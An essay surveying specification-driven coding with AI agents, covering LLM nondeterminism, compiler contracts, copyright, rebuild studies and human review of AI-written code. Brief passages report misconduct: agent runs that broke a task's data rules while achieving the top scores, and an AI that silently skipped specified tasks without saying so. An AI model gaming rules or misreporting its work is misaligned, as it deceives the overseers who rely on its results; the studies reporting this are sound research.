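In January 2026 Drew Breunig published whenwords, a software library (a collection of functions for other programs to use) that contains no code. Its five functions convert between computer timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". Breunig (2026) explained in *All You Need is Specs?* that users get a specification of about 500 lines, 125 tests and a short prompt to paste into a coding agent. They fill in the programming language they want, and the agent writes the five functions and runs the tests until they all pass.

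Breunig tried the specification in Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, and Claude implemented it in every language in one attempt. It also worked as Excel formulas, with some extra effort. These are different programs that satisfy one specification, as one would expect from Wayne's account. But 500 lines is a lot of text for five small functions, and Gonzalez could reasonably object that it saved little work.

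The tests specify much of the library's behavior. Someone has to decide whether an event 90 minutes ago happened "1 hour ago" or "2 hours ago", and a test that pairs the input with the right answer settles this for every programming language. The developer Simon Willison, who linked to whenwords in *A Software Library with No Code* (2026), was astonished by how far coding agents could get with good tests that don't depend on a particular language. The tests still depend on the implementer's good faith, since a program that merely stored the 125 answers would pass them all.

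Breunig didn't expect the method to replace most libraries. People still want shared code when speed matters, testing is complicated, customers need support, a program needs regular security updates, or a community of users finds and fixes bugs together. If someone adds a line to the specification to prevent a mistake found in the Elixir version of whenwords, that line could cause problems in the versions in other languages, or in the code that other agents write. Checking four agents in 20 languages would mean 80 builds and 10,000 test results for this tiny library. SQLite has 51,445 tests, so the same check would produce more than four million results. Breunig would not build on a database that existed only as a specification.

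## Why one prompt can yield different code, and how compilers differ

Breunig counts 80 builds, enough for one by each agent in each language. A second build by the same agent in the same language might also differ.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab posted in September 2025, measured how much a model's output varied under settings that should have made it identical every time. The model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

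At each step, a model scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would continue the text. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random, a process called sampling. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model is writing the bill splitter, and the next token determines whether the first or the last person on the list pays the odd cent. If the token for the first person scores 2, the token for the last scores 1, and all other tokens score far lower, the first person pays with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)). That is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.99% at 0.1.

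At temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then give the same text every time, as long as the scores don't change. Thinking Machines Lab had set the temperature to 0, so the scores must have changed from run to run.

### How other people's requests change the scores

Computing the scores involves adding long lists of numbers. Computers store these in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits, and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the other two fours are lost in the same way. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1,000 and 8, which add to 1,008, and it rounds this to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. Real chips work in binary and usually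 lose much less, but the order still affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different sums.

Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A common explanation for the changing order is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results as they arrive. The lab found this unconvincing because it ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time.

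*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two processors and a request that requires adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. If this is the only request, the software splits the work so that neither processor sits idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor can take whole requests and add the numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would produce 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one. The server would return identical results for an identical batch, but each user controls only one request in the batch and can't see the others.

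This usually makes no difference, because one token scores well above the rest. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different text, and the two versions diverge further. In a program, a small difference can change who pays. The Go function's condition `i < total%n` charges the odd cents to people at the start of the list, while `i >= n-total%n` would charge people at the end. Near-ties seem especially likely at such points, since the prompt gives no reason to choose one version over the other.

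### The price of repetition

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Others have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. SGLang also lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that output can repeat even above temperature 0. Its developers still recommended repeatable output mainly for debugging and reproducing results. On a shared server, a single request for repeatable output can force the whole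 batch through the slower operations, according to *LLM-42* (2026). In one test this cut the server's throughput by 56%.

Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% from such operations and found a way to avoid most of them. While a model writes its answer, they pad each batch to a fixed size with dummy requests, so that the ordinary, faster operations nearly always add numbers in the same order. This raised throughput by 15% to 324% over the earlier fix.

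Deterministic modes don't always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and its competitor vLLM in two configurations each. With a Llama model, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison, but with a Gemma model all four produced mismatches. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they also proved, with machine checking, that its scores don't depend on batching. It ran faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than the ordinary modes. Engineers can therefore remove run-to-run variation if users will accept slower speeds.

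Customers of commercial models mostly can't make that choice themselves. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) sent each prompt 100 times to four such models at temperature 0. Three models' answers varied, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer every time to each of its 30 prompts. However, the answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the 1,000 texts about Feynman were also identical for their first 32 tokens.

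### Early measurements for code

Biographies generated from the same prompt may differ only in wording. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, checked whether programs generated from the same prompt behave differently. They asked ChatGPT for five Python programs for each of 829 problems from three collections, ran the programs on the same tests and compared the outputs. The table gives the share of problems where no test produced the same output from all five programs.

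| Collection | Problems | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

At temperature 1, about 40% of the HumanEval problems had one generated program that passed every test and another that failed them all. For these problems, a developer's first attempt could pass every test or fail them all by chance.

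Much of the disagreement came from mistakes. The CodeContests programs passed only 16% of their tests on average, and incorrect programs can be wrong in many different ways. Today's models make far fewer errors on such problems, so these percentages for early ChatGPT shouldn't be taken as estimates for a current coding agent. Ouyang and colleagues also found that programs tended to be less similar when the problem description was longer. The longer descriptions may have belonged to harder problems, so this doesn't show that adding detail to a prompt increases variation.

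### What compilers guarantee

Compilers don't always produce identical files either, though the differences rarely affect what a program does. If two of the friends compile the bill splitter in different folders, the results can differ because Go's compiler normally records where the source code was. A compiled C program can contain the date and time it was compiled. Contributors to the Reproducible Builds project work to remove such differences, so that anyone can compile published source code and check that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit.

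Some languages also leave certain behaviour up to the compiler. The first C standard, from 1989, allowed compilers to round a negative quotient either up or down. In a C version of the bill splitter, this would have determined whether a $100.00 refund was split correctly. Rounding −10,000/3 up gives −3,333 with a remainder of −1, and the function loses a cent, as it does in Go. Rounding down gives −3,334 with a remainder of 2, so the function adds a cent to two of the shares and the total is correct. In 1999 a new standard required rounding towards zero, so the function now loses the cent with every conforming compiler.

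The 1989 standard called this choice "implementation-defined" and required compiler makers to document it. OpenAI's SPEC.md uses the term in much the same way. C also has undefined behaviour, for which the standard sets no requirements. One example is adding 1 to the largest number that a signed integer can hold. Compilers can assume that programmers never do this, and may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true". The same source code can then behave differently under different compiler settings. Go's specification forbids that assumption and defines the result of the addition.

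C programmers often write code with undefined behaviour without noticing, which is close to what worried Dijkstra about English. But they can use the C standard to settle whether a particular line has undefined behaviour, even if few do.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria, went further with CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language. They proved that it preserves the meaning of programs, using software to check each step of the proof. If B(S) is the set of behaviours that C allows for source code S, and B(M) is the set that the compiled program M can show, the theorem states that B(M) ⊆ B(S) whenever S has no undefined behaviour. Each compilation step is therefore a proven refinement, which may narrow the choices that C leaves open but can't add new ones.

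Most compilers have no such proof. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. These counted as bugs because the C standard determined what the compiled programs should have done.

### Repeatability or a contract

A compiler thus usually produces the same output from the same input, and a language standard also serves as a contract between the programmer and the compiler's makers. To see whether the repeatability or the contract matters more, suppose the friends have a model that always turns the bill prompt into the same Go function, which charges the odd cent to the first person on the list.

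Now one of them changes "split the bill evenly" to "divide the bill evenly", and the new function charges the last person on the list. No rule determines whether the two sentences should mean the same thing. In the Go code, by contrast, renaming `shares` to `portions` throughout the function can't change what anyone pays unless the compiler is faulty.

A new version of the model would cause similar trouble. Zhao and colleagues guarantee repeatable output only when the model, hardware and software stay the same. Qin and colleagues point out that a deterministic system could still return the same wrong scores every time. If a model update moves the odd cent from Anna to Ben, neither version has broken a rule. But if a new Go compiler moved it while the source code stayed the same, the friends could use the language specification to work out which compiler was wrong.

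A contract is useful even without repeatability. Go has a data structure called a map, and the language's specification doesn't fix the order in which a program goes through a map's entries. The standard Go software deliberately varies this order. A bill splitter that kept the diners in a map might charge the extra cent to a different person each time it ran. A programmer can learn from the specification, before writing any code, that the order isn't fixed, and sort the names first.

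English also has rules of meaning, and they provide a loose contract that most readers would agree on for the most part. "Three people" doesn't mean four, and a model that responded to the bill prompt with a calendar app would be wrong by anyone's standard. But no document lists what a request for an even split leaves undefined, and no committee settles disputes about it. People can supply part of the missing contract themselves, as Breunig did with his tests.

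The contract seems to matter more than repeatability to the claim that prompting is programming. It lets someone work out from the text alone what a program will do, and it determines who is at fault when the program does something else. Calling prompts "less deterministic" leaves out the contract and implies that a batch-invariant model would remove the difference between prompting and programming.

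Repeatability matters more to people who regenerate their code whenever they change the specification, because whole applications built from one specification can differ. If a bill splitter generated on Tuesday may be a different program from the one generated on Monday, Monday's test results are weak evidence about Tuesday's version.

Most developers generate the code once and save it, so they have a good reply to worries about variation. The compiled Go function gives the same answers every day, whether a model or a person wrote it, and whatever other versions the model might have written. Two human programmers would also write different functions from the same specification, and few people consider that a defect of programming.

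The reply is a sound defence of using AI-written code, but it makes the first claim harder to maintain because it relies on the saved Go code, not the prompt, to determine who pays the odd cent. It also doesn't cover prompts that developers build into software features.

### Using disagreement to find errors

Variation can also help find bugs. This normally requires knowing the right answer, but Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, showed how to find some bugs without it. They have a model write several programs for one task and run them on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs and the task has only one right answer, at least one program must be wrong.

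The rate at which generated programs disagree gives a lower bound on their error rate. Let E be the probability that a generated program is wrong on a typical input, and I the probability that two independently generated programs disagree on it. They can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so I ≤ E + E = 2E. If pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the error rate must be at least 5%.

Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, generating ten programs per task and running them on 1,000 inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed about two-thirds of the cases in which a model had made errors. Ranking the models by disagreement also gave almost the same order as checking their programs against the correct solutions. In the rest of the cases, the programs were wrong in the same way. For example, if all ten versions of the bill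 splitter lose a cent on refunds, comparing them won't expose the bug.

The method worked better with more variation. On one collection, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 54% at temperature 0.2 to 81% at temperature 1. Generating more programs also helped, though going from 10 to 50 raised the cost from about $9 to $44. If a model were perfectly repeatable at temperature 0, it would write the same program every time and the method would find nothing.

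The inequality depends on each task having one correct behaviour, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous task descriptions could affect their results. The odd cent violates this assumption, because a program that charges it to Anna and one that charges it to Ben give different results, yet both satisfy the specification. Here the difference shows that the task is underspecified, which may be just as useful for the friends to know. An agent could write ten versions, find the bills on which they differ, and ask only about those. This list would be shorter than one of every choice the agent had made, but it would omit any choice that all ten versions made the same way.

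### The Copyright Office on prompts and control

US copyright officials have also considered how much of an output a prompt determines. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so a person who prompts a model is the author of the result only if they controlled its expression. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control. It limited this conclusion to "current generally available technology", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

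Some of the Copyright Office's reasons concern underspecification. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Office wrote that "the gaps between prompts and resulting outputs" show a lack of control, and that the system is largely responsible for filling them. Other reasons concern run-to-run variation. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* says the Office noted that identical prompts can lead to different outputs. The law firm Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) reports that the Office was not persuaded by seeds, because they don't guarantee perfect consistency. Fully repeatable models would weaken the objection to seeds, but they wouldn't fill the gaps in a prompt.

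The Copyright Office drew on older cases about people who hired others to make things. In one, a man was the author of a map because he gave a printer detailed directions that the printer only had to carry out. In another, a court refused to treat a company that had commissioned software as its author, and compared supplying the idea for a program to supplying the disk. A compiler resembles the printer, while a model that receives the bill prompt is more like the hired programmer. The comparison is limited because copyright law doesn't decide what counts as programming. A prompt can itself qualify for copyright if it is creative enough, even when the output doesn't.

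The U.S. Copyright Office has kept to this position. Jason Allen sued after the Office refused to register a picture he had made with the image generator Midjourney unless he disclaimed the AI-generated part. In the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers argued that Allen had supplied ideas and chosen among the results, which didn't make him the author of the generated image, however much effort he had put into his prompts. They added that the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, up from hundreds by January 2025. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* lists filings up to January 2026 and no decision.

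In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026). The case concerned whether an AI system could itself be an author, so it left open how much a person must contribute. In the meantime, Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that some software companies now document what their engineers contribute to AI-written code and rely more on keeping the code secret.

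## Rebuilding software from the same specification

Gabriella Gonzalez had an agent build Symphony from its specification only once, so the failure could have come from bad luck or a bad specification. Repeated builds from the same text make it easier to tell which. Mehta (2026) collected 90 builds of one application for *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*.

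### Ninety versions of one application

The application was a retrospective board, where team members post cards about how their recent work went. Its specification, an OpenSpec document, required boards with columns, cards that users could drag from one column to another, comments, and updates that appeared immediately on everyone's screen. The program also had to store its data in SQLite, a small database, and run in a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs. Claude models did 85 of the 90 runs, under several combinations of settings and tools.

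A human evaluator checked each build against 14 criteria. A feature that worked on the first try earned three points, one that worked after a single corrective prompt earned two, and one that stayed broken earned one, so a perfect build scored 42. The corrective prompts described the error without suggesting a fix.

The table compares runs that had identical settings and no extra tools or design instructions. "High" and "xHigh" are reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model deliberates. CSS is the code that controls a web page's appearance.

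| Model and effort | Runs | Source files | Source lines | CSS lines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, High | 7 | 10–17 | 792–1,319 | 41–626 | 38–42 |
| Opus 4.7, High | 6 | 14–19 | 1,046–1,491 | 273–395 | 39–42 |
| Opus 4.7, xHigh | 6 | 15–22 | 1,048–1,496 | 174–468 | 42 |

The amount of CSS varied fifteenfold among the Opus 4.6 builds, with no clear connection to how well they worked. The build with 41 lines scored 41, one with 543 lines scored 42, and the one with 626 lines scored 38. A language model whose ratings the evaluator verified gave all seven three out of five for looks. In the last row, six programs of quite different sizes all earned full marks. This fits Hillel Wayne's account, since the number of files doesn't matter to people using the board.

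Users couldn't have reduced this variation by lowering the temperature, because Opus 4.7 accepts only the default setting and Opus 4.6 fixes the temperature at 1 when its extended reasoning is on.

### The database that wouldn't compile

Other differences broke the program. In 40 of the 90 runs, the board failed to run in Docker on the first try. A recurring cause was that agents picked a SQLite library with a native module, which has to be compiled for the machine it runs on, and this doesn't work in a minimal container. Runs that chose a version in WebAssembly, a portable format, avoided the problem. Other runs failed because the agents' code relied on a feature that the makers of a web framework had removed.

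The specification required the board to run in Docker, so the broken builds failed to satisfy it because of an error in the code, not underspecification. Leaving the choice of library open looks safe, because people who post cards on the board can't tell which library stores them. A sentence telling the agent to use WebAssembly would still have prevented many of these failures, but its author would have needed to know about the problem, which people usually learn about by building such programs. The developers whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed added implementation detail for similar reasons.

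All 40 deployments worked after corrective prompts. Some of the first-try failures in Mehta's study may also be due to the test setup, since the agents worked in their own command environments and the evaluator checked the results on a Windows computer.

More reasoning prevented most of the failures. Mehta compared 18 runs of Opus 4.7 at High effort with 18 at xHigh, across the same three combinations of tools and prompts. The number of runs that met all 14 criteria on the first try rose from 5 to 16, and corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3. The median cost rose by 9% to 29%, depending on the combination. The specification was the same in every run, so how reliably it produced a working board depended heavily on the model's effort setting.

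A newer model at the same effort had different problems. At High effort, 5 of 26 runs with Opus 4.6 passed the Docker test on the first try, compared with 18 of 24 with Opus 4.7. But the program failed to start on the evaluator's own computer in 10 of 24 runs with Opus 4.7, compared with 1 of 26 with Opus 4.6. Filling the specification with warnings about Docker would have guarded against the older model's mistakes.

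Mehta's study used one application and one human evaluator, and Mehta didn't assign runs to conditions at random. The effects could therefore be larger or smaller elsewhere, though the increase from 5 to 16 perfect builds is too large to attribute to chance.

### Choices that every run makes alike

The boards' appearance was also up to the agents, but it varied little. All 45 Claude Code runs without design instructions scored exactly three out of five for looks. When Mehta added one paragraph asking for a "premium, modern, and polished" interface, the average score over 18 runs was 4.7. Someone who built the board many times without that paragraph might not have realized that its appearance was open to choice, because it hardly changed from one run to the next.

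On Opus 4.7 at xHigh effort, the paragraph about appearance reduced perfect first tries from six out of six to one out of six. In one Opus 4.7 run with the paragraph, the agent found that a blur effect it had added for visual depth had broken card dragging, a required feature.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a model repeats the same unrequested choice when given the same task. They had models write ten programs for each of a set of short programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. In one collection, the ten programs behaved indistinguishably for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the collection. An agent that wrote ten bill splitters and asked the friends only about differences between the programs would often have nothing to ask, even though the prompt left out who pays the odd cent.

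The friends might learn more by having several models write one version each than by having one model write ten. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites an earlier study of ambiguous tasks, which found that two programs behaved differently on 28% of inputs when the same model wrote both, and on 57% when different models wrote them.

### Variation in newer models

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results change when an agent repeats the same work, using several models newer than Mehta's. Agents built 32 web applications, each through a series of ten requests, and another AI model tested the result in a browser after every request. One request, for a page of links, required an unpinned link to return to its old position instead of dropping to the bottom of the list.

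The main score combines quality with the risk that a disappointed user gives up. Each request contributes the agent's average test score on it, multiplied by the agent's lowest average on any earlier request (or by 1 for the first request). The agent's score for the application is the average of these products over the ten requests. An agent that gets half marks on the first request and full marks on the other nine scores 0.50, while one that gets half marks only on the last request scores 0.95.

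Fable 5 averaged 0.694 over three runs of the whole benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.004. GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 0.622 (standard deviation 0.007), and Opus 4.8 averaged 0.608 (standard deviation 0.023). The weaker GPT 5.6 Luna averaged 0.277 and varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.043. Three runs give only a rough estimate. Averaging over 32 applications also smooths out much of the variation within each one, so someone building a single application could see larger swings.

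The kinds of failure differed more clearly. Crashes and failed builds accounted for 17.3% of Opus 4.8's failed tests but 2.2% of Fable 5's. Fable 5 failed fewer tests overall, and a larger share of its failures involved wrong values or styling. People notice a crash immediately but can miss a wrong total, so the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

Variation between runs also matters more when a task has no point at which the result is good enough. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent and an open-weight model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy measure, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the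 seven with the highest scores, so a team that kept the highest-scoring version would have chosen one that violated its instructions.

### Recovering a specification from finished code

Mehta's agents worked from a specification that existed before the code, whereas *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) started from finished code. Paltenghi and Chandra, both at Meta, took 72 changes that developers at a company had made by conversing with a coding assistant. For each change, a language model read the conversation and the resulting code and wrote a specification. A second agent then received the specification and the company's code from before the change, and had to recreate the change without seeing the original.

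The recovered specifications explain the purpose of the change and its essential design decisions, and end with a list of required behaviours. They also have a section of "undiscoverable facts", which an agent couldn't infer from the existing code, such as thresholds and the names of outside services. If the friends asked an agent to add refunds to their bill splitter, it could see from the code that the app counts in cents, but the specification would have to include their rule of refusing refunds after 30 days.

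Paltenghi and Chandra scored each rebuilt change with the formula

`score = 3 × tests + 2 × conditions + alignment`

The first term uses the fraction of tests passed, with test commands taken from the original session. The second uses the fraction of conditions met, such as whether the program counts a failed read separately from a failed delete. A model wrote the conditions from the conversation, the finished code and the developer's own summary, without using the recovered specification. Alignment is 1 if another AI grader judges that the rebuilt code does what the developer wanted and what the original did, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 6.

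In the main example, a developer rewrote a program that deletes the records left behind when a tenant (a separate account within a larger system) closes. The old program tried to delete every possible kind of record, including ones that didn't exist, which wasted a limited allowance of write operations. The new one checks which records exist and deletes only those. The change was more than 100,000 characters long, while the recovered specification had fewer than 10,000. For comparison, another agent rebuilt the change from the summary the developer had written for code review.

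| Text given to the agent | Tests passed | Conditions met | Alignment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered specification | 2 of 2 | 12 of 12 | 1 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Developer's summary | 0 of 2 | 3 of 12 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

The summary explained that the program should look before deleting. But it left out that a failed read must not count as a failed delete, and that the program may skip a tenant only if both of its lists are empty. The second agent merged the two kinds of failure and stopped whenever either list was empty. The summary was therefore underspecified in ways that would matter to someone who cleans up tenants.

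The zero for tests had another cause. The summary didn't name the exact build dependency to switch, so the rebuilt code never compiled and neither test could run. If naming it had been enough for both tests to pass, the score would have been 3.5 with no other improvement. Developers also write such summaries for reviewers who can see the code, as Paltenghi and Chandra point out, so developers have little reason to include everything a rebuild requires.

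### How much detail a rebuild needs

Across the tasks, recovered specifications scored an average of 5.06 out of 6, compared with 4.23 for developers' summaries. The specifications were on average 5.6 times shorter, in characters, than the code changes they described. Paltenghi and Chandra also tried a shorter and a more detailed version of the specifications, and counted how many of the distinctive names and values in the code appeared word for word in each specification.

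| Text given to the agent | Average characters | Average score | Code terms copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | 2,129 | 4.23 | not given |
| Short specification | 2,117 | 4.81 | 23.7% |
| Standard specification | 6,960 | 5.06 | 38.6% |
| Detailed specification | 11,836 | 5.55 | 62.6% |

The short specifications beat the developers' summaries at almost the same length, so the choice of facts mattered as well as the number. The rest of the table partly supports Gonzalez, because rebuilds improved as the specifications took more from the code. But Paltenghi and Chandra suspect that much of the improvement came from copying. The detailed version improved most on alignment, which favours code that resembles the original, and less on behaviour.

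They then tried to improve the 31 standard specifications whose rebuilds had scored below 6. A model compared the original and rebuilt code, looked at a condition the rebuild had failed, and rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguity. It did this up to three times per task. Keeping the best version for each task raised the overall average from 5.06 to 5.74.

This second figure is less impressive than it looks because scores varied between attempts even when the specification stayed the same, with a typical standard deviation of 0.49. Keeping the best of several attempts therefore raises the average even if the specification gets no better. The standard specifications' average of 5.06 is a fairer guide to what one regeneration would achieve, though it leaves out four tasks for which the software running the experiment failed. Of the other 68 tasks, 54.4% passed all three kinds of check.

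### Reviewing specifications instead of code

Paltenghi and Chandra propose that people review specifications rather than code, and that the specification become the official record from which agents can rebuild a program. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes something similar, arguing that code can be replaced, but an error in a specification reappears in every program generated from it.

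A recovered specification for the bill splitter could include the sentence "The first person on the list pays the extra cent." Anna would then learn about a choice that nobody had consciously made, without reading any Go. Programmers are still reviewers under this arrangement, but they review machine-written English instead of machine-written code.

The results don't show that a person could have written such specifications in advance. In the cleanup program, for example, a result of 2 means that a delete failed and 3 means that a read failed. The model that wrote the specification could copy this from the finished code. OpenAI also extracted much of SPEC.md from a working program. In both cases, a person or a model had to settle the details by writing code first. A specification recovered this way may preserve mistakes. If the Go function loses a cent on refunds, a faithful description might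 list the lost cent as intended behaviour.

The existing code also supplied much of what the specifications left out. Paltenghi and Chandra deliberately omitted build settings, naming conventions and the structure of the program because an agent can look them up. In Wayne's terms, a specification may therefore be sufficient in one repository but not in an empty folder. A human reviewer who doesn't know the repository could struggle with such a specification. The second agent may also have learned some of the required behaviour from the tests, since changes to them were already in the working directory, according to the instructions for writing the specifications.

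AI models also did most of the grading. Paltenghi and Chandra checked their graders by running them on code that should fail. None of the old versions of the code satisfied all their conditions, and only 1.4% of programs taken from unrelated tasks did. The test commands were much weaker, passing on 58% of the old versions and 51% of the unrelated programs. Some only checked that the code compiled. Since tests are worth half the points, an agent that changed nothing would have scored at least 3 out of 6 on most tasks.

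Other studies give some idea of how often AI graders make mistakes. Human annotators agreed with the browser-testing model in EvoWeb on 87.7% of 300 tests. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert confirmed 93 of 120 AI verdicts on a first specification and 109 of 120 on the final one. The same expert found that 5 of 30 AI edits to specifications introduced false claims.

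If a team rebuilds each change several times to avoid relying on AI graders, the results can agree and still be wrong. Paltenghi and Chandra compared pairs of rebuilds on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Pairs in which both rebuilds failed scored 0.856, almost as high as the 0.888 for pairs in which both passed. An incomplete specification often led independent agents to similar wrong programs.

### Whether people can catch the errors

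Nobody reviewed a specification in AfterVibe, and Paltenghi and Chandra left such review for future work. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a function's result, so it is a small, formal specification. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions and asked whether each assertion was correct.

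The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases. In one of the paper's examples, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The model's assertion compares only numbers with different values. If the list is 2 and 2 and the limit is 1, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion wrongly reports an error.

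Plain-English explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit, and poor ones made the programmers less accurate and more confident. The assertions were in Python, so people might do better with prose about a system they know. But the functions were small, and a specification of 34 requirements, like the one for the cleanup program, would give people much more to check.

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) report more favorable evidence for the proposal in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*. They collected 394 bugs from programs written by two models, translated the programs into structured English, and had two experienced programmers decide whether each bug was visible in the translation. About 82% were. Underspecified prompts had caused nearly half of the visible bugs, such as one where a program discarded records that the user wanted to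 keep. The 18% that weren't visible mostly involved how Python and its libraries work. Mehta's SQLite module is a similar case, because the container could fail to build even if every sentence describing the board was correct.

Those translations followed the code almost line by line, so they were much more detailed than a recovered specification. To spare people from reading them in full, Yuan and colleagues built a tool that finds suspicious lines and asks the user about them. With GPT-5.4, it asked roughly nine questions per task on ordinary programming problems and 86 on long financial ones. In large-scale tests with a model playing the user, more than half of the questions led to a change in the code. The questions were therefore useful, but answering 86 of them for one program is the kind of extra work that Dijkstra predicted.

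Approving a specification also doesn't ensure that the agent follows all of it. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an online banking project in which people reviewed the specification, used a proof that transfers neither create nor destroy money, and looked at the program's output, but never read the code line by line. The first version appeared to work. But as the specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes skipped whole tasks or sections without saying so, which a reviewer couldn't detect by reading only the specification.

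## What developers do when an agent writes the code

When an agent finishes a task, the developer can read every changed line, skim the agent's summary, try out the program, or just check whether the tests pass. Many practitioners agree that programmers are becoming reviewers, a claim that assumes they mostly read the code. In *Coding with AI*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied 57 YouTube videos in which experienced developers discussed their work. Two of the themes they identified were code review as a bottleneck and code review as the new primary skill.

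Surveys and interviews can establish what developers think they do and why, but opinions like these don't measure what they actually do. Screen recordings show what developers have open and what they click, but not whether they are paying attention. Timed trials measure how long tasks take with and without AI, but researchers need recordings to find out how developers spent that time.

### What developers say about their time

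For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first questionnaire had 158 eligible respondents, the second had 101, and 95 people answered both. All of them used AI coding assistants, most often GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. They rated how much time six tasks took when using AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same.

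By April 2025, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and only 2% said they spent more. Time spent reviewing changed far less, with an average rating of 3.15, where 3 meant "about the same". The average for testing was below 3.

Vella and Blincoe then compared two groups of tasks. They counted designing, writing and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. The table shows the average ratings from 88 people who answered both times.

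| Tasks | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Verification | 2.77 | 2.92 |
| Difference, before rounding | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The difference grew by a statistically significant amount, and this growth is the study's main evidence for a shift toward verification. But the verification rating was still slightly below 3 in April 2025, meaning that, on average, these engineers said AI slightly reduced the time they spent checking. They said it saved them much more time on writing, so checking presumably took up a larger share of the time that remained.

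The questionnaire also had no category for prompting. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI model, evaluating its output and correcting it. People may not think of this work as code review, because they judge each suggestion while they are still writing. One participant described the job as "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". The share of people who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback rose from 14% to 27%, even though 84% reported higher productivity both times.

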